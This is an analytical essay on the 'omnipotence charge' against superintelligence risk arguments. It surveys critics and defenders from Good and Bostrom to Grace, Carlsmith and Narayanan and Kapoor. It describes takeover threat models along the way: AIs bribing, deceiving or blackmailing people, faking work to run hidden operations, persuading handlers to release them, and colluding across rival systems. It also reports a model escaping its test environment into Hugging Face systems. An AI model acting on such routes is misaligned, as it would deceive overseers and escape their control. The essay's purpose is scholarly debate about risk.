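# Is Superintelligence an Unfalsifiable Assumption of Omnipotence?

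## What is the charge, and who makes it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field, from physics to negotiation. Some AI researchers expect companies to build one within years, and some of them fear that people would then lose control of the world to it. Critics of this fear have a recurring objection, the omnipotence charge. They say that arguments for AI risk assume a superintelligence can do whatever a catastrophe would require, and that because nobody states its limits, no observation could count against these arguments.

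The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often drop.

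The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "superintelligence" its usual meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect far cleverer than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) clarifies that the definition excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good only at chess. The definition also excludes the scientific community, which can do things no single person could, because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

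These definitions describe capability, meaning how well a system performs a given kind of task. Power is the ability to change the world as one intends, and it depends on resources, access and other actors as well as on capability. Bostrom's definition includes some of what matters for power, since a machine with superhuman social skills is by definition good at persuading people, but it does not include laboratories, factories or bank accounts. Most of the dispute over omnipotence is about how a machine would get from capability to power.

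### The argument that the critics attack

Bostrom's 2003 paper has the usual case for worry in compact form. In four plain steps it runs:

1. People may build a superintelligence, perhaps soon after they build an AI of roughly human ability, because AIs can help to improve AIs.
2. Its skill at research, planning and persuasion would bring it great power, enough to prevail over anyone who tried to stop it.
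3. Its goals may not match what people want, because its makers may choose the goals badly or make a mistake in specifying them.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction, and because of its power it would succeed. People would lose control of what happens next.

The usual illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Critics have attacked every step of the argument, but the omnipotence charge is aimed at the step about power. Bostrom thought it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful, and "quite possibly" so far ahead of any rival that it could bring about "almost any possible outcome". It could kill, persuade or block other agents.

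Taken literally, this falls short of omnipotence, because the outcomes have to be possible. In a piece for the website Edge, Bostrom likewise wrote of "theoretically possible technologies" that a superintelligence could develop quickly. Physical law limits what any computer can do, and no one in the dispute denies it. But a critic can fairly answer that "possible" covers a great deal. The qualification doesn't limit the claim unless somebody says which outcomes count as possible.

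### Three complaints in one

The omnipotence charge combines three complaints, and critics seldom say which one they are making. The first is that people who argue for AI risk treat high intelligence as if it brought the ability to do anything. The second is that they give an AI ad hoc powers, which are abilities the plot needs but that there is no independent reason to expect. The third is that claims about superintelligence are unfalsifiable, because they rule out no possible observation and so no observation could refute them.

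The charges of omnipotence and unfalsifiability are separate, because a claim can attribute enormous power to a machine and still be testable. Good's own forecast did both. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society beyond imagining. Few people in the debate have ever supposed a more capable machine. Yet the forecast had a deadline, which passed without such a machine. Because Good gave only better-than-even odds, this counts against the forecast without strictly refuting it, whereas an unqualified prediction would have been refuted by 1 January 2001.

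Even a claim about a trivial ability can be unfalsifiable. Suppose someone says that a chatbot is slightly better at mental arithmetic than it appears, and that it hides the difference under every possible test. No score could refute this claim, since a poor score is just what a hidden skill would produce.

Ad hoc powers are a separate matter, because a power can be ad hoc and still testable. A screenwriter might have an AI talk a guard into opening a gate within five minutes because the plot requires it. That ability is ad hoc because nobody has offered a reason to expect it, but an experimenter could easily test it with volunteers.

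The one real link between unlimited power and untestability is that if a being can do anything and nobody says what it wants, every outcome fits, including its apparent defeat, which it might have staged. Once someone says what it wants and by when, the claim can be proved false again. So the problem seems to come mostly from vagueness about aims and dates, and much less from the amount of power. The complaint about falsifiability is also strongest on timing, because superintelligent machines do not exist yet. The AI start-up Mechanize has pressed this point in an essay on doom stories.

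### Mueller's "omnipotence leap"

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, has made the charge in its most direct academic form. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Mueller, 2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, is as much about policy as about machines. Mueller calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), the idea of a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology.

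Mueller argues that the fear of AGI rests on three fallacies. The first is the belief that a machine can have a "general" intelligence. The second is anthropomorphism, in which people attribute goals, desires and an urge to survive to machines. The third, which he calls the omnipotence leap, is the assumption that a machine that reasons better than people do would therefore have unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

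The objection to general intelligence challenges the claim, in the four steps above, that anyone can build a superintelligence. The objection to anthropomorphism challenges the claims about its goals, and only the objection to the omnipotence leap concerns its power. A reader can accept one of Mueller's objections and reject the others. For example, someone might think machines could have general intelligence and strange goals, but still doubt that an extremely clever program in a data centre could do much to achieve those goals.

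Mueller supports that doubt by arguing that computation alone moves nothing. To act on the world, an AI needs effectors, devices such as motors, robot arms, vehicles or weapons, which somebody has to build, power and connect. This seems right, and it refutes the crudest version of the risk argument, in which thinking gives an AI control without any physical means.

The point about effectors is less decisive against the versions that people actually defend. Bostrom had already considered a machine on an isolated computer with only a text channel to the outside, and suggested that it might persuade its handlers to let it out, in which case its effectors would be people. An AI could also act through other computers. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jerry Kaplan,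 a Stanford lecturer and critic of AI doom, reports in his essay *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced attacks. The model needed no body for any of this, though it also got nowhere near a factory or an army. The remaining questions are which machines an AI could reach, which people it could enlist or pay, and who would be guarding them. A critic could test a claim about any one of these.

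Mueller's other example is Bostrom's remark on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence "equipped with advanced nanotechnology" could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. Mueller treats the remark as an instance of the leap. This is understandable, since Bostrom assumes the superintelligence has the nanotechnology and then credits its intelligence with what the nanotechnology does.

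Bostrom does say where the equipment comes from, although the sentence looks like a pure case of an ad hoc power when read by itself. Earlier in the paper, he lists "mature molecular manufacturing" among the technologies that a superintelligence would be likely to develop, because it would do research much better than any human. But he doesn't argue for this step. He says that a superintelligence would speedily develop any technology that people can now foresee, without saying how many experiments that would take, who would run them, or whether the technology works as its enthusiasts hope. The better form of Mueller's complaint is therefore that Bostrom names a source for the power but leaves out the argument connecting the two, which someone could try to supply from chemistry.

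### Earlier versions

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, used the word "omnipotence" before Mueller did, in an October 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) lists among the book's flaws the assumption that "large intelligence entails virtual omnipotence". Davis found this assumption most plainly in the book's promises that a friendly superintelligence would all but eliminate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and would end wars and arms races. He also objected to the idea that the machine could easily outwit the united efforts of eight billion people.

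Davis distinguished this from a milder assumption, that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their spectacular command over nature. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might stand to a person as an elephant stands to a mouse, rather than as a person does. This is an argument from evidence, because Davis treated the link between intelligence and power as something that the history of life could support or weaken.

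The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI pointed out that Bostrom never wrote that intelligence produces omnipotence. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has important limits, and an AI could have a similar advantage over humans without being "magical or all-powerful". This is the defenders' central reply to the complaint about unlimited power, and it is a good one, because a player only needs to be stronger than the opponent to win a contest. MIRI also gave an example of how a fast-thinking AI could get stuck. If a breakthrough needs a giant particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than the speed of thought, and people would find the AI easier to monitor.

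But critics are right to distrust one move in the same reply. MIRI remarked that the link between intelligence and power is trivial if "intelligence" is just a name for a kind of power, then recommended using the word in roughly that way, for the kind of power that does not depend on physical strength or particular surroundings. If so, "a superintelligence would be powerful" is true by definition, and no observation could refute it. The factual question is then whether anybody can build such a thing. MIRI raised substantive questions about this, such as whether an AI's gains in programming ability would accelerate or keep stalling, and whether they would carry over to other skills. It helps to check which sense of "intelligence" a writer is using, since a claim that is true by definition can make a factual claim seem more certain than it is.

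Later critics put the charge in religious terms. In a talk in Zagreb published as *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski rebuilt Bostrom's argument from six premises: minds exist, they are ordinary matter, much better minds than ours are possible, computers still have plenty of room to improve, an artificial mind would run at electronic speed, and it would want to redesign itself. He found most of these easy to grant, but he mocked the conclusion, an AI with "all the attributes of God". In his parody, a team trains a robot to tell jokes. Over a weekend it rewrites itself until it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, everyone who hears it dies laughing, and it then builds spaceships to look for new audiences. He was mocking the ad hoc way in which skill at one thing grows, without explanation, into skill at everything.

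Cegłowski also compared AI risk to string theory, a branch of physics famous for lacking experimental tests, and called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment" with the technology of the day. Yet much of his talk offers evidence against the claim that intelligence brings power. He said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost to emus in the 1930s, and that a chip designer on a desert island would need centuries to make a microchip. If such cases count against the claim, then observations can test it. Perhaps Cegłowski was attacking both a general claim about intelligence that he thought false and a detailed story about the future that he thought nobody could check.

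Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of WIRED, made his case in that magazine the following April. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) identified five assumptions behind the takeover scenario, including that intelligence can grow without limit and that a superintelligence could solve most problems. Kelly called the resulting belief more like a religion, a myth, and he called the faith in pure intellect "thinkism". He argued that no amount of thinking about existing papers will reveal how a cell ages, because cells have their own pace and experiments on them take time, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. His complaint is about missing evidence rather than untestability. He allowed that the assumptions might turn out true. He also predicted that no single artificial mind will do everything humans do better than they do it, and predicting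 the opposite of a claim concedes that the claim is testable.

The explicit complaint about falsifiability comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) discusses Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks gives the example of Isaac Newton, who, if shown a modern phone, could not guess how it worked and so could not guess what it was unable to do. He thinks people are in the same position with AGI. He argues that when a technology is far enough off to look like magic, no one knows its limits, so claims about it are no longer falsifiable. People often told Brooks that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be, and he replied that this was not an argument.

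He was surely right about that exchange. A person who answers every doubt with "you underestimate it" has given no reason for the claim and hasn't risked being proved wrong. In the Newton example, however, Newton could not have listed the phone's limits, yet he would have been badly wrong to conclude that it could do nothing remarkable. Not knowing a technology's limits is a reason to be very uncertain about what it can do, and it doesn't justify confident scepticism any more than confident alarm.

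### The critics of 2025 and 2026

As AI systems improved, critics had more evidence to work with, and some began to test the old argument against it. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis compared Good and Bostrom's chain of reasoning with what had happened since 2023. He reported no case of sustained self-improvement by an AI and no sign of strategic awareness. He added that progress was becoming more expensive. Yearly spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

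That last comparison is weak, because a test with a maximum of 100 has to show shrinking gains as models near the top. The paper's picture of current models as narrow artefacts has also dated quickly. The more interesting problem is that El Louadi placed superintelligence among speculative risks, in contrast with risks that meet the scientific standard of falsifiability, yet wrote in the same paper that the record refutes the core mechanism. The same claim cannot be both unfalsifiable and refuted. He had grounds to say only that nobody had confirmed it.

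On 10 September 2026, the American computer scientist and author Cal Newport restated the complaint about ad hoc powers in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. A day earlier, several employees of the AI company Anthropic had said publicly that the systems they were building could kill billions of people. Newport answered that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, and that the companies dodge this problem by saying their models will work out how. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, a "rhetorical crutch" that spares people the technical details.

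Cegłowski and Davis had complained about what the finished machine could do. Newport instead complains about how it comes to exist, with self-improvement serving as an ad hoc power that supplies all the others. To his credit, his own position could be proved wrong. He says that many key inventions are still missing and that making large language models bigger will not be nearly enough. A reader objected beneath the essay that, between early 2026 and September, the best models had gone from no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, to solving it completely. One test does not settle the matter, but this is the right kind of reply, and it would be impossible if the dispute were about nothing observable.

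More essays followed that autumn. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objected to the source of the extinction story, blaming the AI industry for imposing it. On 23 November, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) set out to separate AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

### Powers and motives

Many critics who sound as if they are making the omnipotence charge are objecting instead to the idea that an AI would want to harm or overrule anyone. Kaplan, for example, does not object to the idea of AIs that improve themselves step by step, but he denies that they have goals beyond the ones people set. He takes the Hugging Face incident as proof, because the model finished its assigned task and reported the results after it escaped.

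Kaplan touches on power only when he turns to self-improvement "without limit." He says that every process levels off, and gives the example of a web browser that a programmer speeds up from ten seconds per page to one second and then to a tenth of a second, but that can never deliver the page before the user asks. That is true, but the browser still became a hundred times faster. We learn little from knowing that a limit exists about the headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. A risk argument needs only enough headroom for an AI to come out ahead of humans.

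The omnipotence charge is about an AI's powers, not its motives. The two need separate evidence, since an AI with terrible goals may be too weak to matter, and one with no goals of its own may be very dangerous when it serves a person who has some. Even a critic who argues only from motives has trouble avoiding the question of powers. Kaplan writes that if some villain orders an AI to wipe out humanity and "magically gives it the capability to do so", the fault lies with people and not with the machine. That may be so, but the dispute is over whether the capability would take magic.

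## Which powers do arguments for AI risk actually claim?

Mueller, Davis and Cegłowski all say that people who fear AI believe in something close to omnipotence, and readers can check this against what those people wrote. Claims about an AI's power come in three strengths. The strongest is that the AI could do anything. A weaker claim is that it could overpower everyone, even if people noticed the threat, united against it and used their best tools. The weakest is that it would have a winning edge, enough to beat its rivals in some circumstances, for example if they were divided or had already put it in charge of their computers.

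The claim that an AI would have a winning edge is the easiest of these to believe, though it can be the hardest to test. One task that an AI could never do would refute the claim that it can do everything. But someone who claims only that an AI would win in some circumstances can blame any failure on the circumstances, unless they specified them beforehand.

### How capable must the AI be?

The main statements of the risk argument attribute specific powers to an AI, not omnipotence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closer to omnipotence than most, in a chapter on six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes them more plainly in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022).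 The AI works out how to build better AI, makes better plans than humans could imagine, manipulates human psychology, hacks into software across the world, develops advanced weapons and quickly makes a fortune. All of these skills are far beyond any human's. The main reason to expect them is that the first can produce the rest, an inference Newport calls a rhetorical crutch.

Karnofsky words two of the entries so that success is part of the ability. The AI avoids any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop, and its weapons are quick and cheap to make yet strong enough to overpower human militaries. An AI with those abilities wins by definition, and critics can fairly object to that. Great skill at research is a reason to expect better weapons, but showing that they would beat every army takes a further argument from physics and manufacturing. Bostrom's own labels are more restrained,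 since "technology research" describes a kind of work without specifying how much it achieves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make the boldest claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They define superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", which means choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. They make an exception for problems where there is little room to beat humans, so even this superintelligence is not omnipotent. But steering well means bringing about the chosen outcome, so the definition already includes some of the AI's power, as it did in MIRI's reply to Davis. The factual part of their argument is their reasons for expecting such a machine, mainly that computers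 can run faster than brains, copy themselves and help to improve their own design.

Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on superpowers or superintelligence. He imagines AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so its makers could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Those copies would form a workforce 5 to 10% as large as the world's, and they could earn money and rent computers to run more copies. He assumes for the sake of argument that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, and concludes that they could succeed against "the combined forces of the entire world".

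An obvious objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that a large population of AIs "would likely be able to find some way" to protect itself. On its own, that is the kind of unspecified power critics complain about, but he also gives specific examples. The AIs could bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They could fake their work, so that a company believed its AIs were making profits while they ran their own operation on its machines. They might already be operating military drones, because people had given them the job. Human criminals and spies already do the first two, so these aren't ad hoc powers. It is much less clear whether AIs could do them on the necessary scale without anyone noticing.

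The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes an AI less capable than Bostrom's and more capable than Karnofsky's. It must outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. It must also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. It need not be superintelligent, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith admits that his threshold includes some systems too weak to pose much of a threat, and he doubts that anyone can state a level of capability both necessary and sufficient for danger.

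Carlsmith also keeps intelligence separate from success. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at activities such as planning, learning and communicating, and expressly not better at achieving objectives. Whether intelligence brings victory is therefore an open question, which he treats as a separate step in his argument with its own probability. He gave only a 40% chance that, if AI systems had seized power in unintended ways and done more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage, this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. Combined with his other estimates, this produced a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers could expect to see the claims "falsified or confirmed".

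Carlsmith puts the odds of AI winning at 40%, which he would hardly do if he thought it omnipotent. His argument requires only that AI systems have enough of an advantage to win many separate contests for power. No single AI has to defeat the world, because many systems in different places could each take a little power until people had none left. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, by contrast, requires an AI that can overpower everyone, because they predict the same outcome whoever builds it and whatever precautions the builder takes. The superpowers Bostrom describes are also that strong.

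Karnofsky's case is harder to classify. He says that AIs could overpower everyone, but most of his essay describes AIs with enough of an advantage to win in specific circumstances. In his main scenario, people do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful because it is profitable, and the AIs that people would turn to for help are on the other side. He also considers a world where people limit human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. In that world, a single AI would have to break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few human allies, and then earn money to pay for more copies. This would require much more of the AI, and Karnofsky offers little support for it beyond the poor state of computer security.

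So a critic could rule out every one of Bostrom's superpowers without refuting Karnofsky's main scenario or Carlsmith's argument. Both still depend on the assumption that capability turns into power, which critics have challenged directly.

### Does intelligence bring power?

A common argument for the link is MIRI's comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on cleverer humans. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much cleverer. He adds that a single human without education or equipment would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

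Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, built a fuller objection on this kind of evidence in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his, and who shared and stored what they learned. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other arrangements that help millions of people coordinate.

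If this is right, then an AI slightly cleverer than a person should not be able to do what a whole society does. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project. Even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, working on it, about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs. Grace says that anyone who expects a single, mildly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

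Grace also doubts that intelligence beats other advantages, such as money, allies, social standing and the trust of other people. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, by her rough figures, and Mensa, the high-IQ society, "isn't a major force in the world". These comparisons between people would show little if human abilities were too alike, but Grace uses chess to argue that human skill can vary widely even where power does not. The best human players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, and amateurs, by the guesses she found, are somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random.

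The evidence about income is weaker than it looks. Salaries measure what clever people gain within a system of laws and markets that stops them from simply taking what they want, and members of Mensa don't work together towards a common goal. The evidence therefore tells us less about an AI that broke the law, or a million AIs that cooperated. It does fit the situation Grace expects at first, in which AIs do paid work within the ordinary economy. In that case the wages would probably go to the AIs' owners, and the AIs would lack the legal rights and trust that help people gain power.

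Grace's best guess is that AIs would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, the true sources of human power might favour AIs even more than raw intelligence would. She thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AIs do in total. They probably could not take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

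Grace's objection is therefore strongest against stories about one brilliant machine, and much weaker against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of workers, who resemble a society more than they resemble Alice. Carlsmith anticipated part of the objection. He agrees that the powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, but notes that AIs could also form groups and use technology.

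Carlsmith also argues that people would give AIs the positions and trust that Grace expects them to lack. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees would design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would also seize power if it got them more food. The scientists know this and keep them in a laboratory. Then a pandemic breaks out. Carlsmith thinks that somebody would let the chimpanzees help, and that politicians and companies who refused their help would start losing to those who accepted it. People in this story choose to give the chimpanzees influence for ordinary reasons, so the chimpanzees don't need to be irresistible to get it.

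### Narayanan and Kapoor against the AI Futures Project

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose dropping the word "intelligence" from the discussion and focusing on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that modern humans are therefore already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They count AI among these tools and say there is no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who have an AI to help them.

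They then break the fear of AI into two causal steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power and growing power leads to a loss of human control. Unlike critics who expect progress to stop, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think people who worry about superintelligence have given up too early on preventing the first step. Those people assume that a very capable AI will get power somehow, so they work on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep power away from it through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and the security rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. The financial controls and safety regulations that already surround important decisions also help. Kapoor made the same point in an episode recorded for the Carnegie Endowment,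 saying that even a capable system needs choices by people and institutions before it has power in the real world.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, published a reply in the summer of 2025. It doubted that the point about power was central to the disagreement, and said that raising it obscured more than it clarified. Its favourite answer was a half-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, even though size has no single scale. A snake may be forty feet long and six inches wide, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. The group argued that Mozart was likewise certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if it may be pointless to ask whether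 he was cleverer than Einstein, and that nobody could make good predictions about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this.

This is a good defence of the word "intelligence", and it answers the complaint that the comparison is meaningless. But it doesn't answer the argument about power, because knowing that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew doesn't tell us how much power he had in Vienna.

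The group does address power elsewhere in its reply, when it discusses how fast AI will spread. It argues that AI companies with a superintelligence can use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also expects AIs to improve themselves until its opponents' calculations about what an AI cannot do no longer matter. This prediction fits the omnipotence charge better than anything else the two sides wrote, because it sets aside every limit a critic might name without an explanation of how the AI would get past any of them. For its reasons, the group refers readers to its published forecasts. Those forecasts cover how soon AI will become extremely capable and how fast it will improve, and even if they are all correct, the question of how the AI would get a law changed or a factory built remains open.

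Narayanan and Kapoor raised roughly this question in a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they wrote that the reply mostly "talks past us". They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, making a program faster does not give it a bank licence. But the words "and should be" add a recommendation, which people may or may not follow, to a description of the limits that exist. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction.

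The same follow-up shows that critics of AI risk arguments also make claims that are hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core thesis "almost tautological" for readers who share their assumptions, and say that a new breakthrough in AI should not make anyone doubt it, because the thesis is about the slow process by which AI capabilities come to affect society. This is reasonable, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI could count against the thesis, and they would need to say how much of it would be enough.

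The two sides also disagree about what sort of opponent the safeguards would face. The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary computer security works well against common criminals but not against the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which will find another way in. Intelligence agencies therefore also check that their own staff are loyal, and the group thinks AI companies must do the equivalent with their models. This comparison assumes part of what it needs to show. The Mossad is dangerous because it has a state's money, agents and legal protection as well as clever people, and the two sides dispute how an AI would get those resources.

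The group makes a better argument in its reply. Narayanan and Kapoor find no great gap between an AI and people who have AI to help them, but that holds only if the helpers are reliable. If the defenders' AIs have the wrong goals too, the group says, "there is no defense". In its own scenario, an American and a Chinese AI that are supposed to guard against each other strike a deal instead. To do this, an AI would need people to depend on it and some way of reaching an agreement with the other side's AI, but it would not need superhuman intelligence.

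Armies may come to depend on AI in this way, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. The AI Futures Project objects that military competition would push governments to loosen their control of civilian AI as well, since armed forces buy their best models from ordinary AI companies. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four of these companies. The case for external limits is therefore least developed for militaries, which might give an AI weapons that it would otherwise have to invent or steal.

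## Can a claim about superintelligence be tested before one exists?

The complaint about falsifiability draws on Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this standard because a single black swan would refute it. Finding a black swan would prove the statement "there is a black swan somewhere", but finding only white ones wouldn't refute it, because there might be a black one where nobody has looked.

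The most basic claim about an AI's power is that some plan exists by which a superintelligence could gain control of the world. This claim is like the statement about the black swan. An AI that carried out such a plan would confirm it, but if experts showed that ten thousand plans would all fail, a defender could still answer that a cleverer mind would think of another. Popper placed claims like this outside empirical science until somebody made them more definite, but he did not regard them as false or meaningless.

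A defender can make a claim about superintelligence testable by specifying the AI's money, computing power, time and opponents in advance. A critic can sometimes refute an existence claim without checking every case. Nobody has examined every design for a perpetual motion machine, but the conservation of energy rules them all out. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count impossibility results of this kind as predictions, because anyone who accepts them should expect a different future from someone who doesn't.

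Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die does better by Popper's standard because it is a universal statement, like the one about white swans. One superintelligence that left people alive would refute it. Defenders could still avoid refutation by deciding afterwards that the machine had not been a superintelligence, or that it was waiting to act, so they would have to define superintelligence and set a deadline in advance.

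Even with both in place, nobody can run the test until someone builds the machine, and if the claim is true, nobody will survive to record the result. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) says that people should not test the extinction hypothesis empirically unless they are already confident that it is false. It adds that even gathering indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one.

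### How theories survive bad news

Popper's standard is also too simple for ordinary science. A theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the telescope works and that nobody mislabelled the data. When a prediction fails, scientists can blame an assumption and keep the theory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from this that observations seldom refute a theory decisively, and that scientists should compare how probable the rival explanations are, given all the evidence.

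If scientists can always blame an assumption, they need a way to tell a reasonable repair from an excuse, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed one. As *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) explains it, a research programme has a hard core that its followers refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they will adjust. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. That repair predicted a new planet in a particular part of the sky, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts, and degenerating if they only protect the core.

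Lakatos's test requires every repair to predict something new, but *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) points out that he did not require every such prediction to succeed promptly, because that might lead people to abandon a good programme too early.

The argument for AI risk fits this picture fairly well. Its hard core is that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could overpower people. Its belt contains assumptions about how engineers will build such an AI, how soon, and what weaker systems will be like before then. Defenders have rightly revised the belt a good deal as AI has changed. Lakatos's test is whether those revisions predicted anything that other people did not already expect.

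### The Mechanize essay

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It mainly disputes the book's claim that AIs trained with anything like today's methods will have preferences alien to ours. The founders agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence, but they want a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems. Without that, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with these developments.

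The essay reaches the question of power only later, when Barnett and colleagues compare the book to theology because it develops extensive theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" and supports them with long chains of abstract reasoning. They distinguish "theological" from "wrong", saying that belief in a flat Earth is wrong but at least starts from something people observed. They give little detail on which powers they find idealized, so this part of the essay adds less to the omnipotence charge than its title suggests.

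The essay makes one testable claim about power. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, so people would see problems and correct them. They compare these AIs to Microsoft, which they say is too strong for anyone simply to switch off and far too weak to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares instead divide history into a time before an AI can kill everyone and a time after, with a single chance to get the AI's goals right before the second begins. Barnett and colleagues would be wrong if AIs went directly from harmless to unstoppable.

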